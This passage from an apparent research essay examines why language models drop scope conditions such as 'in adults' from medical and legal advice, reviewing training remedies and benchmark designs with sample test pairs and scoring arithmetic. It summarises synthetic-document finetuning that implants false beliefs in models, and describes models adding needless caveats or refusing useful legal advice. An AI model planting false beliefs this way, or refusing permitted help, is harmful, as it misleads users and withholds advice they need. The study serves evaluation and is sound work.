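Slocum and colleagues did prevent belief in one variant, by training the model on chats that opened with a system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation). In the prompt, they gave the false account, stated that it was false and told the model to pretend it was true. When they tested the model without the prompt, it no longer treated the claim as true, whichever class the claim belonged to.

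The same instruction was less effective at the top of documents. There it fully prevented belief only in egregious claims, although it substantially lowered belief in the others on a test that presents the true and false accounts side by side. The researchers suspect that the chat training changed how the model plays a role without changing its ordinary answers.

A simpler explanation may be that the system prompt contained the whole false account, so the model could take its answers from there and had less to memorise. The document experiments count against this, because the model still came to believe the false account when the longer disclaimer summarised it. However, the team did not report a chat version with the account but without the instruction to pretend, so the effects of the two cannot be separated.

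This variant is more encouraging for scope conditions than the disclaimers are. The model learned to repeat the claim only when a particular instruction was present. "Recommend CT when the patient is an adult" has a similar form, although its condition has to come from the user's question.

### Named sources made little difference

A source attribution such as "according to the Infectious Diseases Society of America" might affect how firmly models learn a recommendation if they gave more weight to trustworthy documents. Slocum and colleagues tested for this effect with three versions of their documents, which attributed the false claim to well-known real people and institutions, to believable fictional ones, or to nobody recognisable. All three versions implanted the claim about equally well.

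Replacing technical language with everyday language reduced belief on some tests. But it also made the documents more generic, so the lower scores may be unrelated to credibility. Clear statements of the claim and consistency across documents mattered much more than realism.

### How a model can learn to trust a tag

An earlier experiment seems to show the opposite. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024) showed that finetuning can teach a model to absorb statements with one label more than those with another.

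The researchers used facts about 4,000 famous people, with six questions about each, and replaced most of the names with random aliases. A short definition linked each alias to a name. For example, "xyz" might replace "Cleopatra", and its definition would be a tag followed by "xyz" and "Cleopatra". The tags were random six-character strings, so they had no meaning before training.

In the first stage, the team finetuned Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on definitions and on questions with answers. If a definition had the reliable tag, the answers always fitted the person it named. For example, if it linked "xyz" to Cleopatra, the answer to "What did xyz do?" was "Queen". If a definition had the unreliable tag, the answers never fitted, so it might link "abc" to Socrates while the answers described someone who had lived in the UK. Definitions and questions were separate training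 examples, so the model had to connect them itself.

The second stage contained only definitions of new aliases, with no questions. A third of the definitions had the reliable tag, a third had the unreliable tag, and a third had a tag that was new to the model. The researchers then asked about the new aliases, this time counting an answer as correct if it fitted the definition, whatever its tag. The model did better on aliases with the reliable tag than on those with the unreliable one. Nothing in the second stage rewarded this difference, so it must have come from the first.

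The researchers found some evidence of how this works. A *gradient* is the direction in which training would adjust a model's parameters to predict one example better. The cosine similarity of two gradients *g* and *h*,

cos(*g*, *h*) = (*g* · *h*) / (‖*g*‖ ‖*h*‖),

is higher when they point in more similar directions. The team calculated it for definitions the model had not yet trained on and questions about the same people. The similarity was higher for definitions with the reliable tag, so learning one of these would also improve the answers more.

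The model may also store the tag with the definition and check it when answering. The researchers trained a probe to recover the tag from the model's activations during a question. The probe failed for the usual word order, which makes this explanation less likely, but the cause remains unsettled.

The effect was statistically clear but small. On questions that asked directly for a person's name, definitions with the new tag did better than those with the reliable one, so some of the effect may come from the model learning to discount the unreliable tag. The effect also depended on word order, and on these questions it appeared only when the name came last. In a further test, the team skipped the first stage and used "is" and "is not" as tags. Even a plain English "not" was only partly effective, because the model absorbed the "is" statements better on questions that asked for a name, but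 not on questions about facts such as where the person had lived.

### Do the results conflict?

The two results probably don't conflict, because the labels differed in how useful they were for prediction. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' tags indicated whether a definition would help with later questions, so a model that ignored them made worse predictions. Slocum and colleagues' disclaimers predicted almost nothing about the text that followed, and no training question had an answer that depended on them.

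A test by Krasheninnikov and colleagues supports this explanation. When each tag was right for only half of the definitions, the model stopped distinguishing between the tags. When each tag was right for 95% of them, the model relied more on the tag than on whether a definition agreed with the answers.

The studies also measured different things. Krasheninnikov and colleagues compared two labels and found that a model absorbed statements with one label more than statements with the other. Even in the first stage, the model absorbed some of the unreliable definitions. Slocum and colleagues tested whether a warning could stop a model from absorbing a claim that appeared in 40,000 documents. A modest learned preference might make little difference when a claim is repeated that often.

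Sutradhar and Roger (2026) show in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* that a model can learn what a label means from many varied examples. They finetuned Qwen3 8B on documents about thousands of false facts, with a tag before each document that stated the fact. They then put a new false fact in the tag and asked questions about it. In 9% of its answers to simple questions, the original model acted on the fact without mentioning the tag. That share rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000.

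Their tag contained the fact itself, so the model didn't have to infer where a claim applied. But the results suggest a way to test disclaimers properly. Researchers could first train a model on disclaimed claims and on questions about them that it must answer with "that is false", then test whether a disclaimer stops it from learning new claims as true.

### From false claims to "in adults"

These experiments bear only indirectly on scope conditions such as "in adults". A disclaimer rejects a claim, whereas a scope condition leaves it true for some people. A model that ignores a disclaimer learns something false, but one that ignores "in adults" learns the default answer, which is right for most patients.

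A single disclaimer also has to cover hundreds of tokens, while a qualifier such as "in adults" usually sits beside the claim and may appear each time the claim does. The qualifier should therefore be easier to learn, though its closeness to the claim doesn't guarantee that a model will learn it. Zhang and colleagues' models gave the common answer to rarer questions even though their training text contained no false statements.

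Other documents also help more with scope conditions. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, none of the synthetic documents gave the true answer. A normal corpus contains pages about children that recommend ultrasound, and those pages make age useful for predicting the scan. If a quality filter removes them, the model may learn very little from the words "in adults" in the remaining pages.

Finetuning also differs from pretraining. It starts from a model that has already learned about the world, and here it repeated one claim over about 20 million tokens. In pretraining, a claim competes with billions of other sentences, and the model may see it only a few times. The rates from either study therefore shouldn't be applied to a pretraining corpus. Still, if a model can explain a qualification when it reads one, developers can't conclude that training on the qualification worked. Overbroad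 medical claims are also usually plausible, and plausible claims were the ones that disclaimers failed to stop.

### Source and date labels

A developer could add a label such as "United States, 2026, adults" before a passage. This would keep conditions that are clear from a website or heading but missing from the passage itself.

Large-scale tests have used simpler labels. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes a method that puts each document's web address before its text for most of pretraining, then omits the addresses at the end so that the model can work without them. The method sped up pretraining by as much as 33%. Adding a suitable address to a prompt could also improve performance and reduce harmful output. These results concern general ability, and the study did not test whether the models kept conditions or what happened after post-training.

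Labels can also do harm. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) reports experiments on artificial languages with fully known rules. Models trained on labelled text were worse than models trained without labels at inferring the text's hidden properties from a short prompt. With a longer prompt, both inferred these properties about equally well, and the models trained with labels did better on later tasks. A parent's question is short and has no label, so this harm could affect the people who most need the condition.

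A label for the whole document can also be too coarse. Gargano and Nelson's table has advice for three groups of patients, so each piece of advice would need its own label. A wrong label might be worse than none, especially if most labels are right and the model has learned to rely on them.

### Loss masking

*Loss masking* leaves chosen tokens out of the loss. The model still reads them and can use them to predict what follows, but training doesn't teach it to write them.

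Slocum and colleagues put a short marker before every synthetic document and excluded the marker from the loss. Without the marker, finetuned models brought up the implanted fact in unrelated conversations. The masked marker greatly reduced this while preserving most of the models' belief in the fact. When they included the marker in the loss, belief fell on some tests, so training on even a few extra tokens can affect what a model believes.

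What to mask from the loss depends on what the model should learn. If a developer masks "in adults" in "In adults, the usual first scan is CT", the model can still use the age group to predict "CT", but this sentence no longer teaches it to state the age group. A label such as "United States, 2026" is a better candidate for masking, because users don't want to see it in every reply.

Developers often mask questions when they finetune chat models, but this may remove useful training. In Slocum and colleagues' chat experiments, training only on the assistant's answers implanted facts less well than training on both sides of the conversation. A developer could also mask an overbroad claim and keep the rest of its page, so that the model gets the context without learning to repeat the claim, but none of these studies tested that.

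### Questions and contrasting examples

The most promising remedy is to train on questions whose answers depend on the condition. The condition then helps the model predict the answer, whereas Slocum and colleagues' disclaimers did not help with prediction.

Anuyah, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *CondRelBench*, offer a model for such examples. One medical source says that having two or more births lowered breast cancer risk only among women with a BRCA1 mutation. From claims like this, the researchers made five versions:

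| Version of the claim | Correct label |
|---|---|
| Keeps the condition | Supported |
| Replaces it with a different condition | Not enough evidence |
| Removes it | Not enough evidence |
| Contradicts it | Not supported |
| Keeps it but contradicts the relation | Not supported |

The strictest score requires a model to label all five versions of a claim correctly. Llama 3.3 70B did this for about 20% of the claims from medical papers and about 20% of those from Reddit posts. After finetuning on synthetic examples, it reached about 58% on the papers and 45% on the posts. The same training reduced Qwen2.5 32B's score to zero on both. On Reddit posts, Qwen then accepted only a third of the claims that kept their condition, so it was rejecting far too many supported claims. The models were given the source, so these scores measure reading and don't show that the models would recall the condition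 later.

Contrasts also need to include details that should make no difference. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) found that finetuning could teach a model to use new information in a question even when it conflicted with stored knowledge. But the model didn't learn when to use it, and its accuracy was low when the information was irrelevant.

The contrasts should also run in both directions. *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning* (2026) changed patient details so that a warning did or did not apply. Models had particular trouble withdrawing a warning that was no longer needed. Specialised medical models answered 38.3% of the changed questions correctly, compared with 45.5% for general open models and 56.2% for commercial ones. These groups also differ in size and design, but in a closer comparison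 of Google's Gemma 3 27B with its medical version, medical training raised accuracy without removing the imbalance, so more medical text is unlikely to be enough to correct it.

Developers can train models on contrasts in several ways. *MediEval* (2025) proposes training on pairs of clinical statements, one supported by the patient's record and one not, with an extra penalty whenever the model ranks the unsupported one higher. A pair could be "start with ultrasound" and "start with CT" for the same seven-year-old.

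*In-context distillation*, one of the remedies in Penman's table, relies on models handling warnings well when the warnings are in their prompt. One copy of the model, the teacher, gets the document with a note that it is fictional. A second copy, the student, trains on the document without the note and is also trained to match the teacher's answers to questions about it. For appendicitis, the teacher could get a guideline with all its conditions and answer questions about different patients, and the student would learn to give the same answers without seeing the guideline. The drawback is that every subject needs its own questions and answers.

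Penman's Goggles avoid this problem. They are small networks that edit the gradients during finetuning so that the model learns the documents' content as fiction. Training one set took about 190 GPU-hours, and the set then worked on new documents without new questions. But each set applies the same frame to everything, and it stopped working when the learning rate (the size of each training step) was lower than the one used to train it. Distillation looks like a better fit for scope conditions, because the right age group changes from sentence to sentence, whereas "this is fiction" can apply to a whole document.

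Hedges need a different method. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) finetunes a model to add hedges that match its confidence. This training may restore a missing "probably", but a model can be completely confident in a claim about CT and still leave out "in adults".

### A small training set for appendicitis

The set below combines these ideas. The answers assume that a doctor has already decided that the patient needs a scan.

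| Type | Text or question | Answer | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document | In the United States, for nonpregnant adults with suspected appendicitis, the usual first scan is CT. | – | States the default with its conditions first |
| Document | In the United States, for children with suspected appendicitis, the usual first scan is ultrasound. | – | Makes age useful for predicting the scan |
| Question | A man of 40 in Ohio may have appendicitis. Which scan comes first? | CT | First half of a matched pair |
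| Question | A girl of seven in Ohio may have appendicitis. Which scan comes first? | Ultrasound | Second half of the pair |
| Question | A man of 40 in Ohio, who has blue eyes, may have appendicitis. Which scan comes first? | CT | Adds a detail that should change nothing |
| Question | A girl of seven in Ohio has had an unclear ultrasound. Which scan could come next? | MRI or contrast CT | Prevents "child" from always meaning ultrasound |
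| Question | A man of 40 in Sweden may have appendicitis. Which scan comes first? | Ultrasound | Changes the country and keeps the age |
| Question | Someone in Ohio may have appendicitis. Which scan comes first? | Usually CT for a nonpregnant adult and ultrasound for a child. How old is the patient? | Teaches the model to state the condition when the question leaves it out |

The documents put the condition before the scan because of the word-order effect in Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment. That effect concerned aliases and names, so a real training set should include other orders too, if only because users phrase questions in many ways. The model should train on the documents' full text. For the questions, a developer could try training with and without loss masking.

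Eight examples would at most teach a model about appendicitis, and it might just memorise the answers. Sutradhar and Roger's results suggest using hundreds or thousands of subjects. For some subjects, the developer should train the model on only the documents and keep the questions for testing, much as Krasheninnikov and colleagues did in their second stage. A second model, trained on the documents alone, would serve as a control. If only the first model gets the held-out pairs right, the training questions have taught it to apply conditions that it has only read. None of the studies above ran this experiment with scope conditions.

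## Testing a deployed model for missing conditions

Anyone who can question a deployed model can test it for missing conditions, even without access to its training data. A single question is not enough, because a model that answers "ultrasound" for a child with suspected appendicitis may have taken the child's age into account, or it may give the same answer for patients of any age.

### Five criteria for a conditional question

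Parekh and colleagues released their benchmark, CondMedQA, in February 2026. They count a question as conditional only if it meets five criteria. The table applies the criteria to one of their questions, "What imaging test is preferred for suspected appendicitis in children?"

| Criterion | In the appendicitis question |
|---|---|
| The question states a specific condition | "In children" |
| Without the condition, there is a default answer | CT |
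| The right answer differs from the default | Ultrasound |
| The default is right in typical cases, and the other answer is right because of the condition | CT suits most adults, and ultrasound spares children the radiation |
| Removing the condition brings the default back | Without "in children", the answer is CT again |

The question meets all five criteria in the United States but not in Sweden, where ultrasound is the first choice for patients in general. A model that ignored the child's age could still give the right answer there, so the question wouldn't test whether the model takes age into account. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, checks whether the same question could have different right answers in different regions because local rules differ. If so, the question has to name the region.

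### How the team built the questions

For each of the 100 questions, Gemini 3 Pro used two Wikipedia articles to write the question, the right answer, the default answer and an explanation of why the condition changes the answer. A program then removed candidates that had no patient condition, had identical right and default answers, duplicated another question, had several valid answers or linked to a missing article. Team members checked the rest.

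In 57 of the questions, the condition is another illness or a failing organ. Another 23 are about choosing a scan, 16 are about pregnancy, childhood or old age, and 4 are about drug interactions or genetics.

Three people with medical expertise then independently reviewed 30 of the 100 questions. All three agreed on whether the question was conditional in 29 cases, but on whether the answer was correct in only 20. Experts can therefore disagree about an answer even when they agree that the condition matters, and their disagreement on ten answers doesn't show that those answers were wrong.

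At least one answer in the key doesn't fit its question. The question is which tuberculosis drug "should be replaced" for a patient who has HIV and takes protease inhibitors. A system using condition-gated reasoning, the team's own method, answered rifampin, the drug to replace. The key has rifabutin, the replacement, and the researchers counted rifampin as a reasoning error.

### The bupropion question

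The team illustrates its largest category with the question "Which antidepressant for MDD is contraindicated in patients with bulimia?" (MDD is major depressive disorder). The answer is bupropion, which can raise the risk of seizures in these patients. The team lists sertraline as the default.

Without the condition, the question becomes "Which antidepressant for MDD is contraindicated?" Sertraline answers a different question, about which drug doctors usually prescribe. The item therefore has no valid default answer, so it fails the second criterion and, as a result, the fourth and fifth. A model can answer the item by recalling one fact about bupropion, without changing any recommendation.

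Asking which antidepressant to start in a patient with bulimia wouldn't fix the problem if sertraline is the default, because bulimia gives no reason to change it. The writer needs a case where bupropion would be the natural choice, such as a patient with depression who also wants to stop smoking, and can then add bulimia in the second question. To check any item, the writer can delete the condition and see whether the listed default answers the remaining question.

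### What the baseline scores show

The table gives the scores on CondMedQA without the team's own method. Exact match is the percentage of answers identical to the key after a program standardises details such as capital letters. Word overlap (F1) gives partial credit for shared words. "Zero-shot" means the model received only the question.

| Model | Zero-shot, exact match | Zero-shot, overlap | With retrieval, exact match | With retrieval, overlap | Step by step, exact match | Step by step, overlap |
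|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 22 | 41.3 | 44 | 52.4 | 40 | 52.8 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 34 | 39.0 | 44 | 52.0 | 49 | 53.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30 | 36.2 | 47 | 52.4 | 50 | 58.7 |

GPT-5.2 scored only 22%, lower than two much smaller and older models. With 100 questions, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way, so chance could explain some of the gap. Answer format probably explains more of it. GPT-5.2 had the lowest exact match of the three when it received only the question, but also the highest word overlap, as one would expect if it often gives the right answer in a longer phrase.

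The same gap appears on MedHopQA, a set of 400 medical questions that mainly require chaining facts together rather than applying conditions. GPT-5.2 scored 20.5% on exact match and Qwen2.5 scored 43.2%, but their word overlap was much closer (47.9 and 51.1). A particular weakness with conditions would not produce this pattern.

Word overlap is not a safe replacement. If *P* is the share of the answer's words that are in the key and *R* is the share of the key's words that are in the answer, then

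F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

The answer "ultrasound first because of radiation" is correct for the child with appendicitis, but it scores 0.33 because only one of its five words matches the key. For another CondMedQA question, about a pregnant woman who may have a blood clot in the lung, the key is "V/Q scan". The wrong answer "CT scan" scores 0.5 because half its words match.

In the retrieval test, the team gave each system the source documents for the question, so the system did not have to find them in a large library. The 44% score therefore measures how well a model uses the right source, though the format problem affects this score too.

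None of these scores measures how often a model carries over the default answer. The team did not ask the default questions, so a model that answers wrongly about a child may not know the answer for adults either. The key lists a default for every question, so anyone with the models' answers could at least count how many wrong answers match the default.

### Scoring pairs of questions

*Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning* describes MedPIC-Bench, a test with linked pairs. The researchers started from published lists of drugs that are risky for older adults, for children or in pregnancy. For each rule in those lists, they recorded the drug, the patients it covers, the recommended action and any exceptions, and checked every field against the source. Scripts turned the rules into multiple-choice questions, and experts reviewed all 467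 questions.

The researchers asked the two questions in each pair separately and gave credit only if the model got both right. The 28 models solved an average of 20% of the 89 pairs. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 48.3%. GPT-5.2 correctly answered 52.5% of the questions with changed patient details but solved only 29.2% of the pairs, so scoring single questions would have made it look much more reliable.

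A model can also mention a condition without using it. One rule calls for a lower dose of the painkiller tramadol in older adults whose kidneys clear less than 30 ml of blood a minute. The patient in the question cleared 52 ml, so no reduction applied. One model noted the figure and identified the right option, but still chose tramadol because of a general concern about kidney disease. The researchers found that, among wrong answers in cases where a warning no longer applied, the models had mentioned the changed detail in 85.6% and kept the same drug in 69.8%. A tester should therefore score the final recommendation separately from the explanation.

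### When the condition is a place

In law, the missing condition is often the jurisdiction. In *CrossLex*, Yang, Tan and colleagues (2026) wrote sets of facts without naming a legal system, then asked about them under the law of China, California and Germany. For example, if a 16-year-old buys a paid online membership, the contract may depend on a guardian's approval in China and Germany, while in California the minor may be able to cancel it.

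When the question named one jurisdiction, GPT-5.6 was correct 99.6% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 100%. When the models had to match each of the three jurisdictions to its own conclusion, GPT-5.6 scored 43.7%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 40.5% and Claude Opus 4.8 86.9%. This could mean that models have learned the rules but mix up where they apply.

How the questions were chosen makes both results harder to interpret. The team kept a question only if GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 all gave the same answer, and lawyers then reviewed it. This filter removes questions that confuse current models, which helps explain the near-perfect scores. The low matching scores are surprising, because close predecessors of GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had to agree on those questions too. A difference in answer format or scoring may partly explain them.

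A user may not name a country. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) reports that models infer the jurisdiction partly from the language of the question, and that they can infer the wrong one in an otherwise fluent answer. A parent in Ohio who writes in Swedish might get advice that applies in Sweden. Testers can check this by translating a question while keeping the stated place the same.

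### When the condition is a date

*Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) tests whether models apply the version of German law in force at the time of the events. In one question, a tenant objects to an eviction notice by email in February 2025. The objection is valid, but before 1 January 2025 the law required a signed letter.

A model drafted 697 questions, and two senior law students and a lawyer kept 312. They rejected some because the outcome was the same under both versions of the law. The appendicitis question in Sweden has the same problem. Anyone who generates test questions with a model should expect to discard many of them.

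On questions about laws that had changed after its training data ended, GPT-5.1 gave the right outcome 40% of the time, but its legal reasoning was never fully correct. When the system retrieved only the legal text in force on the relevant date, right outcomes rose to 83% and fully correct reasoning to 46–50%. Many of the questions were yes-or-no, so a model that applied the wrong law could still guess the right outcome. "Which scan comes first?" is a better test question than "Is CT the right first scan?" because its answer is harder to guess.

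Nicolaysen (2026), in *norregel*, asked models for amounts, percentages and age limits in Norwegian law on a given date. Each question comes with the rule's past values, so the scoring program can separate outdated answers from those that are wrong in some other way. Of the 880 main questions, Claude Opus 5.5 answered 46.7% correctly, gave outdated answers to 6.5% and was wrong in some other way on 46.4%. If the test had scored answers only as right or wrong, someone could have blamed old training data for most of the errors.

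Nicolaysen also tested whether models give more outdated answers for rules that changed after their training cutoff. In a second run, the rate was 17.8 percentage points higher for these rules. But these rules have more past values, so a wrong guess is more likely to match one by accident. When only the most recent past value counted as outdated, the difference fell to 3.9 points, and its interval included zero. In a test for default carry-over, the tester should likewise write down one default answer for each pair before asking the model anything.

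### A fuller test

Test writers who work from sources should start with a guideline that gives different advice to different groups. For each pair of questions, one without the condition and one with it, they should record the default answer, the condition, the answer it leads to, the sentence that supports each answer, the country and the date. Someone who didn't write the pair should then answer both questions from the source alone. If their answers differ from the key, the pair needs revision.

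Each pair becomes a set of questions. Here the patient is a boy rather than a girl, so that he differs from the man only in age.

| Question type | Example | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Default | A man of 40 in Ohio may have appendicitis and needs a scan. Which comes first? | CT |
| Matched condition | A boy of seven in Ohio may have appendicitis and needs a scan. Which comes first? | Ultrasound |
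| Irrelevant condition | A man of 40 in Ohio, who has a son of seven, may have appendicitis and needs a scan. Which comes first? | CT |
| Direct request | In the United States, which patients with suspected appendicitis should not normally have CT first, and what should they have instead? | Must include children and ultrasound |
| Source supplied | The matched question, with the guideline passage above it | Ultrasound |
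| Open | What scan do they do in Ohio if they think it's appendicitis? | States the age condition or asks for the age |

The irrelevant condition is meant to catch a model that reacts to the words "of seven" instead of the patient's age. Without it, a model that changed its answer whenever a question contained an extra detail could get every matched question right. Rewording is another useful control. *This Treatment Works, Right?* (2026) describes a set of patient questions in positive and negative versions. Both versions rest on the same trial evidence, so the model should reach the same conclusion.

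The tester should put each question in a new conversation, since an earlier question could remind the model of the exception. Asking each question several times also helps, because if a model fails only three times in ten, a single run would often miss the problem. Repetition can also show that a failure is consistent. In a test of nested legal exceptions in *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) ran seven failed questions ten more times each, and Claude Opus 4.6 got all 70 attempts wrong, so the errors were not due to chance.

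For the short questions, the prompt should ask for the last line to contain only the answer. The scoring program may still be unable to interpret some responses, such as refusals and answers with no number or more than one. In Nicolaysen's first run, it could not interpret 94% of Claude Haiku 4.5's answers. Testers should count such answers separately and read a sample of them before drawing conclusions about the model's knowledge.

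### Open questions and needless caveats

Real questions often leave out the condition. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) notes that exam questions contain everything needed for one right answer, while patients' questions are often short and lack important clinical details. A model could pass every matched question and still recommend CT first to a parent who doesn't mention the child's age.

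When a question leaves out facts that the answer depends on, a good answer says which facts those are. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) compares answers to a tenant whose landlord won't repair the heating. One answer gives a single deadline as if it applied everywhere. Another refuses to give legal advice, which avoids a false statement but is useless to the tenant. The preferred answer explains that deadlines and remedies depend on the place, the lease, the date of notice and the court or agency involved.

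Some open questions should also come from a user who hopes for a particular answer. *DLawBench* (2026), a benchmark of legal consultations, has an error category for answers that develop the rules in the client's favour and suppress the exceptions. The equivalent here would be a question from a father who writes that he wants the most accurate scan for his son and has read that it's CT.

If a test only rewards including conditions, a model can score well by adding as many as possible. When Simpson and colleagues tried to fix missed exceptions by adding instructions about them to the prompt, the number of eligible cases that Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly rejected fell from 7 to 4, but the number of ineligible cases it wrongly approved rose from 0 to 20. Its accuracy on the 68 cases fell from 89.7% to 64.7%. Their company, Aethis, develops a competing rule engine, but the trade-off is easy to believe,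 given how many unsupported qualifications GPT-6 Astra added in Liao and colleagues' experiment.

An open answer can therefore earn one point for each needed condition it states, and lose one point for each invented condition and half a point for each needless caveat. A condition is invented if no reliable source supports it. A caveat is needless if it is true but wouldn't change what anyone asking the question should do.

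The answer "Adults usually get CT, and children get ultrasound first" scores 1. If the model adds that people over 60 also need ultrasound first, which the guideline doesn't support, and that image quality varies between hospitals, the score is 1 − 1 − 0.5 = −0.5. The weights are a matter of judgment, so the tester should report the three counts as well as the total. Graders should also check other current guidelines before calling a condition invented, because one source rarely lists every exception.

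An LLM judge can grade a large set of open answers, but it needs testing on correct answers because it may flag them as wrong. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) measures such false alarms in judges that check whether answers are up to date. In Prior and colleagues' study, a judge agreed well with a legal expert overall (kappa 0.75), but less well (0.59–0.64) on answers written without the curated legal texts, where missing conditions are most likely.

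### Scoring the test

Suppose a tester writes 200 pairs, and the model answers the default question correctly in 180. The other 20 can't show default carry-over, since the model didn't have the right default to carry over. In the 180 remaining pairs, the matched questions give these results:

| Answer to the matched question | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Correct | 120 |
| The default answer | 45 |
| Another wrong answer, a refusal or an unreadable answer | 15 |

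The carry-over rate is

45 / 180 = 25%.

With 180 independent pairs, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be from 19% to 31%. The margin is wider if many pairs come from the same guideline. The tester should also report that the model solved 120 of the 200 pairs, or 60%, because the carry-over rate leaves out the 20 failed defaults.

The next step is to look at how the model handled the direct request and the supplied source in the 45 pairs with carry-over:

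| Result | Pairs | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Names the exception when asked directly | 27 (60%) | The model can recall the exception but didn't apply it |
| Doesn't name it, but answers correctly with the source | 12 (27%) | The model couldn't recall the exception but can use it |
| Doesn't name it, and fails even with the source | 6 (13%) | The model can't apply the text, or the question is faulty |

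For the 27 pairs, making the model check for exceptions before it answers looks more promising than adding training text. But the direct request for exceptions is also a hint that they exist, and a model could name children as an exception to almost any medical advice.

To measure this guessing, the tester can make the same request about recommendations that apply to adults and children alike. Suppose the model wrongly names an exception in 20% of these. If it guesses at the same rate whenever it doesn't know the exception, and it really knows *k* of the 45, then

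*k* + 0.2(45 − *k*) = 27,

which gives *k* = 22.5. Four or five of the 27 would then be lucky guesses. Requiring the alternative as well as the group ("children, who get ultrasound") makes guessing harder.

In the 12 pairs where only the source helped, giving the model a relevant passage with the question could solve the problem. These results don't show that the exception was missing from the training text. Calderon and colleagues found that models had stored many facts they could not reliably recall, and asking directly is only one way to look for such facts.

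A person should check the last six before attributing them to the model. The passage may be ambiguous, or the key may be wrong, as it was for the tuberculosis question. If two of the six are faulty, they must be removed from the whole calculation, which leaves 43 of 178, or 24%. In the rest, the model may have failed to read or apply the text, and adding more sources is unlikely to fix that.

The tester should also run the 27 pairs with the source supplied. The tramadol case suggests that some models recognise a condition and still give a familiar answer, so a few of the 27 might fail even when the model is given the guideline.

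### Why disclaimer counts measure something else

In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 real patient questions to language models, three times each. The share of answers with a medical disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 0.97% for the 2025 models. This widely reported drop seems to show that models have become less careful.

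The downward trend is clear, although the set of models differs from year to year. The 2022 figure comes from GPT-3.5 Turbo alone. In 2024, the average was 7.5%, but Gemini 1.5 Flash still gave disclaimers in 57.2% of its answers.

The researchers counted disclaimers, which they defined as statements that the model is not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. They excluded suggestions to see a doctor. By this definition, "I am not a doctor, but CT is the usual first scan for appendicitis" contains a disclaimer, while "CT is the usual first scan for adults, but children should have ultrasound first" does not.

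Disclaimers could therefore become less common while models state more conditions, or the reverse. Questions about drug safety and interactions show how little the two are related. Conditions such as pregnancy, kidney disease and other medicines are especially important there, yet only 2.5% of the answers across all years had a disclaimer. That percentage doesn't measure how many answers mentioned pregnancy.

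Sharma and colleagues studied a different risk, that people will mistake a fluent answer for a doctor's advice, and a disclaimer may reduce that risk. To find missing conditions, a tester has to take the specific limits stated in a source and check whether the model's answer includes them. Marking both disclaimers and missing conditions in the same set of answers would show whether the two are related.

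### Keeping the test useful

It's a problem if a public test's questions and answers get into the training data, because a model can memorise them. The guideline itself can be in the training data, since the test is meant to show whether the model learned the guideline and applies it.

Nicolaysen keeps the benchmark questions private and includes a canary string in the files. This is an unusual piece of text that can reveal whether the files have ended up in a training set. But Nicolaysen built the benchmark with Claude Code and later found that the account was set to share chats to improve Anthropic's models, so Nicolaysen can't rule out that some sessions containing the questions went into training. A tester should check such settings first, keep part of the test private and write some new pairs for each round. A much higher score on the published pairs than on equally difficult new ones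 would suggest memorisation.

Guidelines change too. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) found that 24–64% of the time-sensitive questions in the benchmarks it examined were out of date by July 2025, so some correct answers counted as errors. In a conditional test, the problem can be harder to notice. If American doctors began to use ultrasound first for adults as well, "ultrasound" would still be right for the child, but the pair would no longer test whether the model uses the patient's age. Each pair therefore needs a next review date, and the reviewer has to check both answers.

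The model can also change even if its name doesn't. Simpson and colleagues ran the same test with the same prompt in March and April 2026, and GPT-5.4's score on insurance cases rose from 96.6% to 100%, a difference of only two cases out of 58. The change in Claude Opus 4.6 on another part of the test is more convincing. Its errors fell from seven to one, and in March it had failed all 70 repeat attempts on those seven questions. Testers should therefore report the test date with the model's name. They should also use the same app or website as the people the test is meant to protect, because its hidden instructions and search tools can affect the answers.

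When repeating the test, comparing individual pairs is better than comparing totals. Suppose carry-over falls from 45 pairs to 36 after an update because the model now gets 12 of the old failures right but fails three pairs it used to get right. If the update had made no real difference, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3 would occur about 4% of the time, so the improvement is probably real. But the three new failures, which the totals alone would not show, may matter more than the overall improvement to the people they affect.

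## Finding out why a condition is missing

Suppose a model fails the test and answers "CT" for the seven-year-old boy. The training text may have lacked the advice about children because the developer never collected it, or because a filter or rewriter removed it. The text may have included the advice, but the model didn't learn it. The model may have learned it in pretraining and then lost some of it in post-training. Or the model may still be able to apply the advice, but something in this prompt or the decoding settings stopped it from doing so.

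The model's answers can't show which of these happened, because different training histories can lead to the same behaviour. Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026), in *Language Models Generalize to Human-like Word Order Preferences*, altered 100 million tokens of Wikipedia so that no noun had more than one modifier. Their models were never trained on a phrase like "two fluffy dogs", yet they preferred the normal word order to errors like "fluffy two dogs" in 70–76% of test pairs, where chance is 50%. Someone who saw only these results would probably assume that the training text contained nouns with more than one modifier.

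A model can also get a fact right after sentences stating it are removed from the training data. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained a small model on Wikipedia and found that it correctly answered roughly 660 of the 3,221 facts that the text supported well. They then deleted the sentences that mentioned both halves of one of those 660 facts, such as Warsaw and Poland, along with many that mentioned only one half, and trained a new model. It still got roughly 400 of the 660 right. The filter may have missed some mentions, but a right answer is weak evidence that a particular sentence was in the data.

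An investigator with more access can rule out more of the causes:

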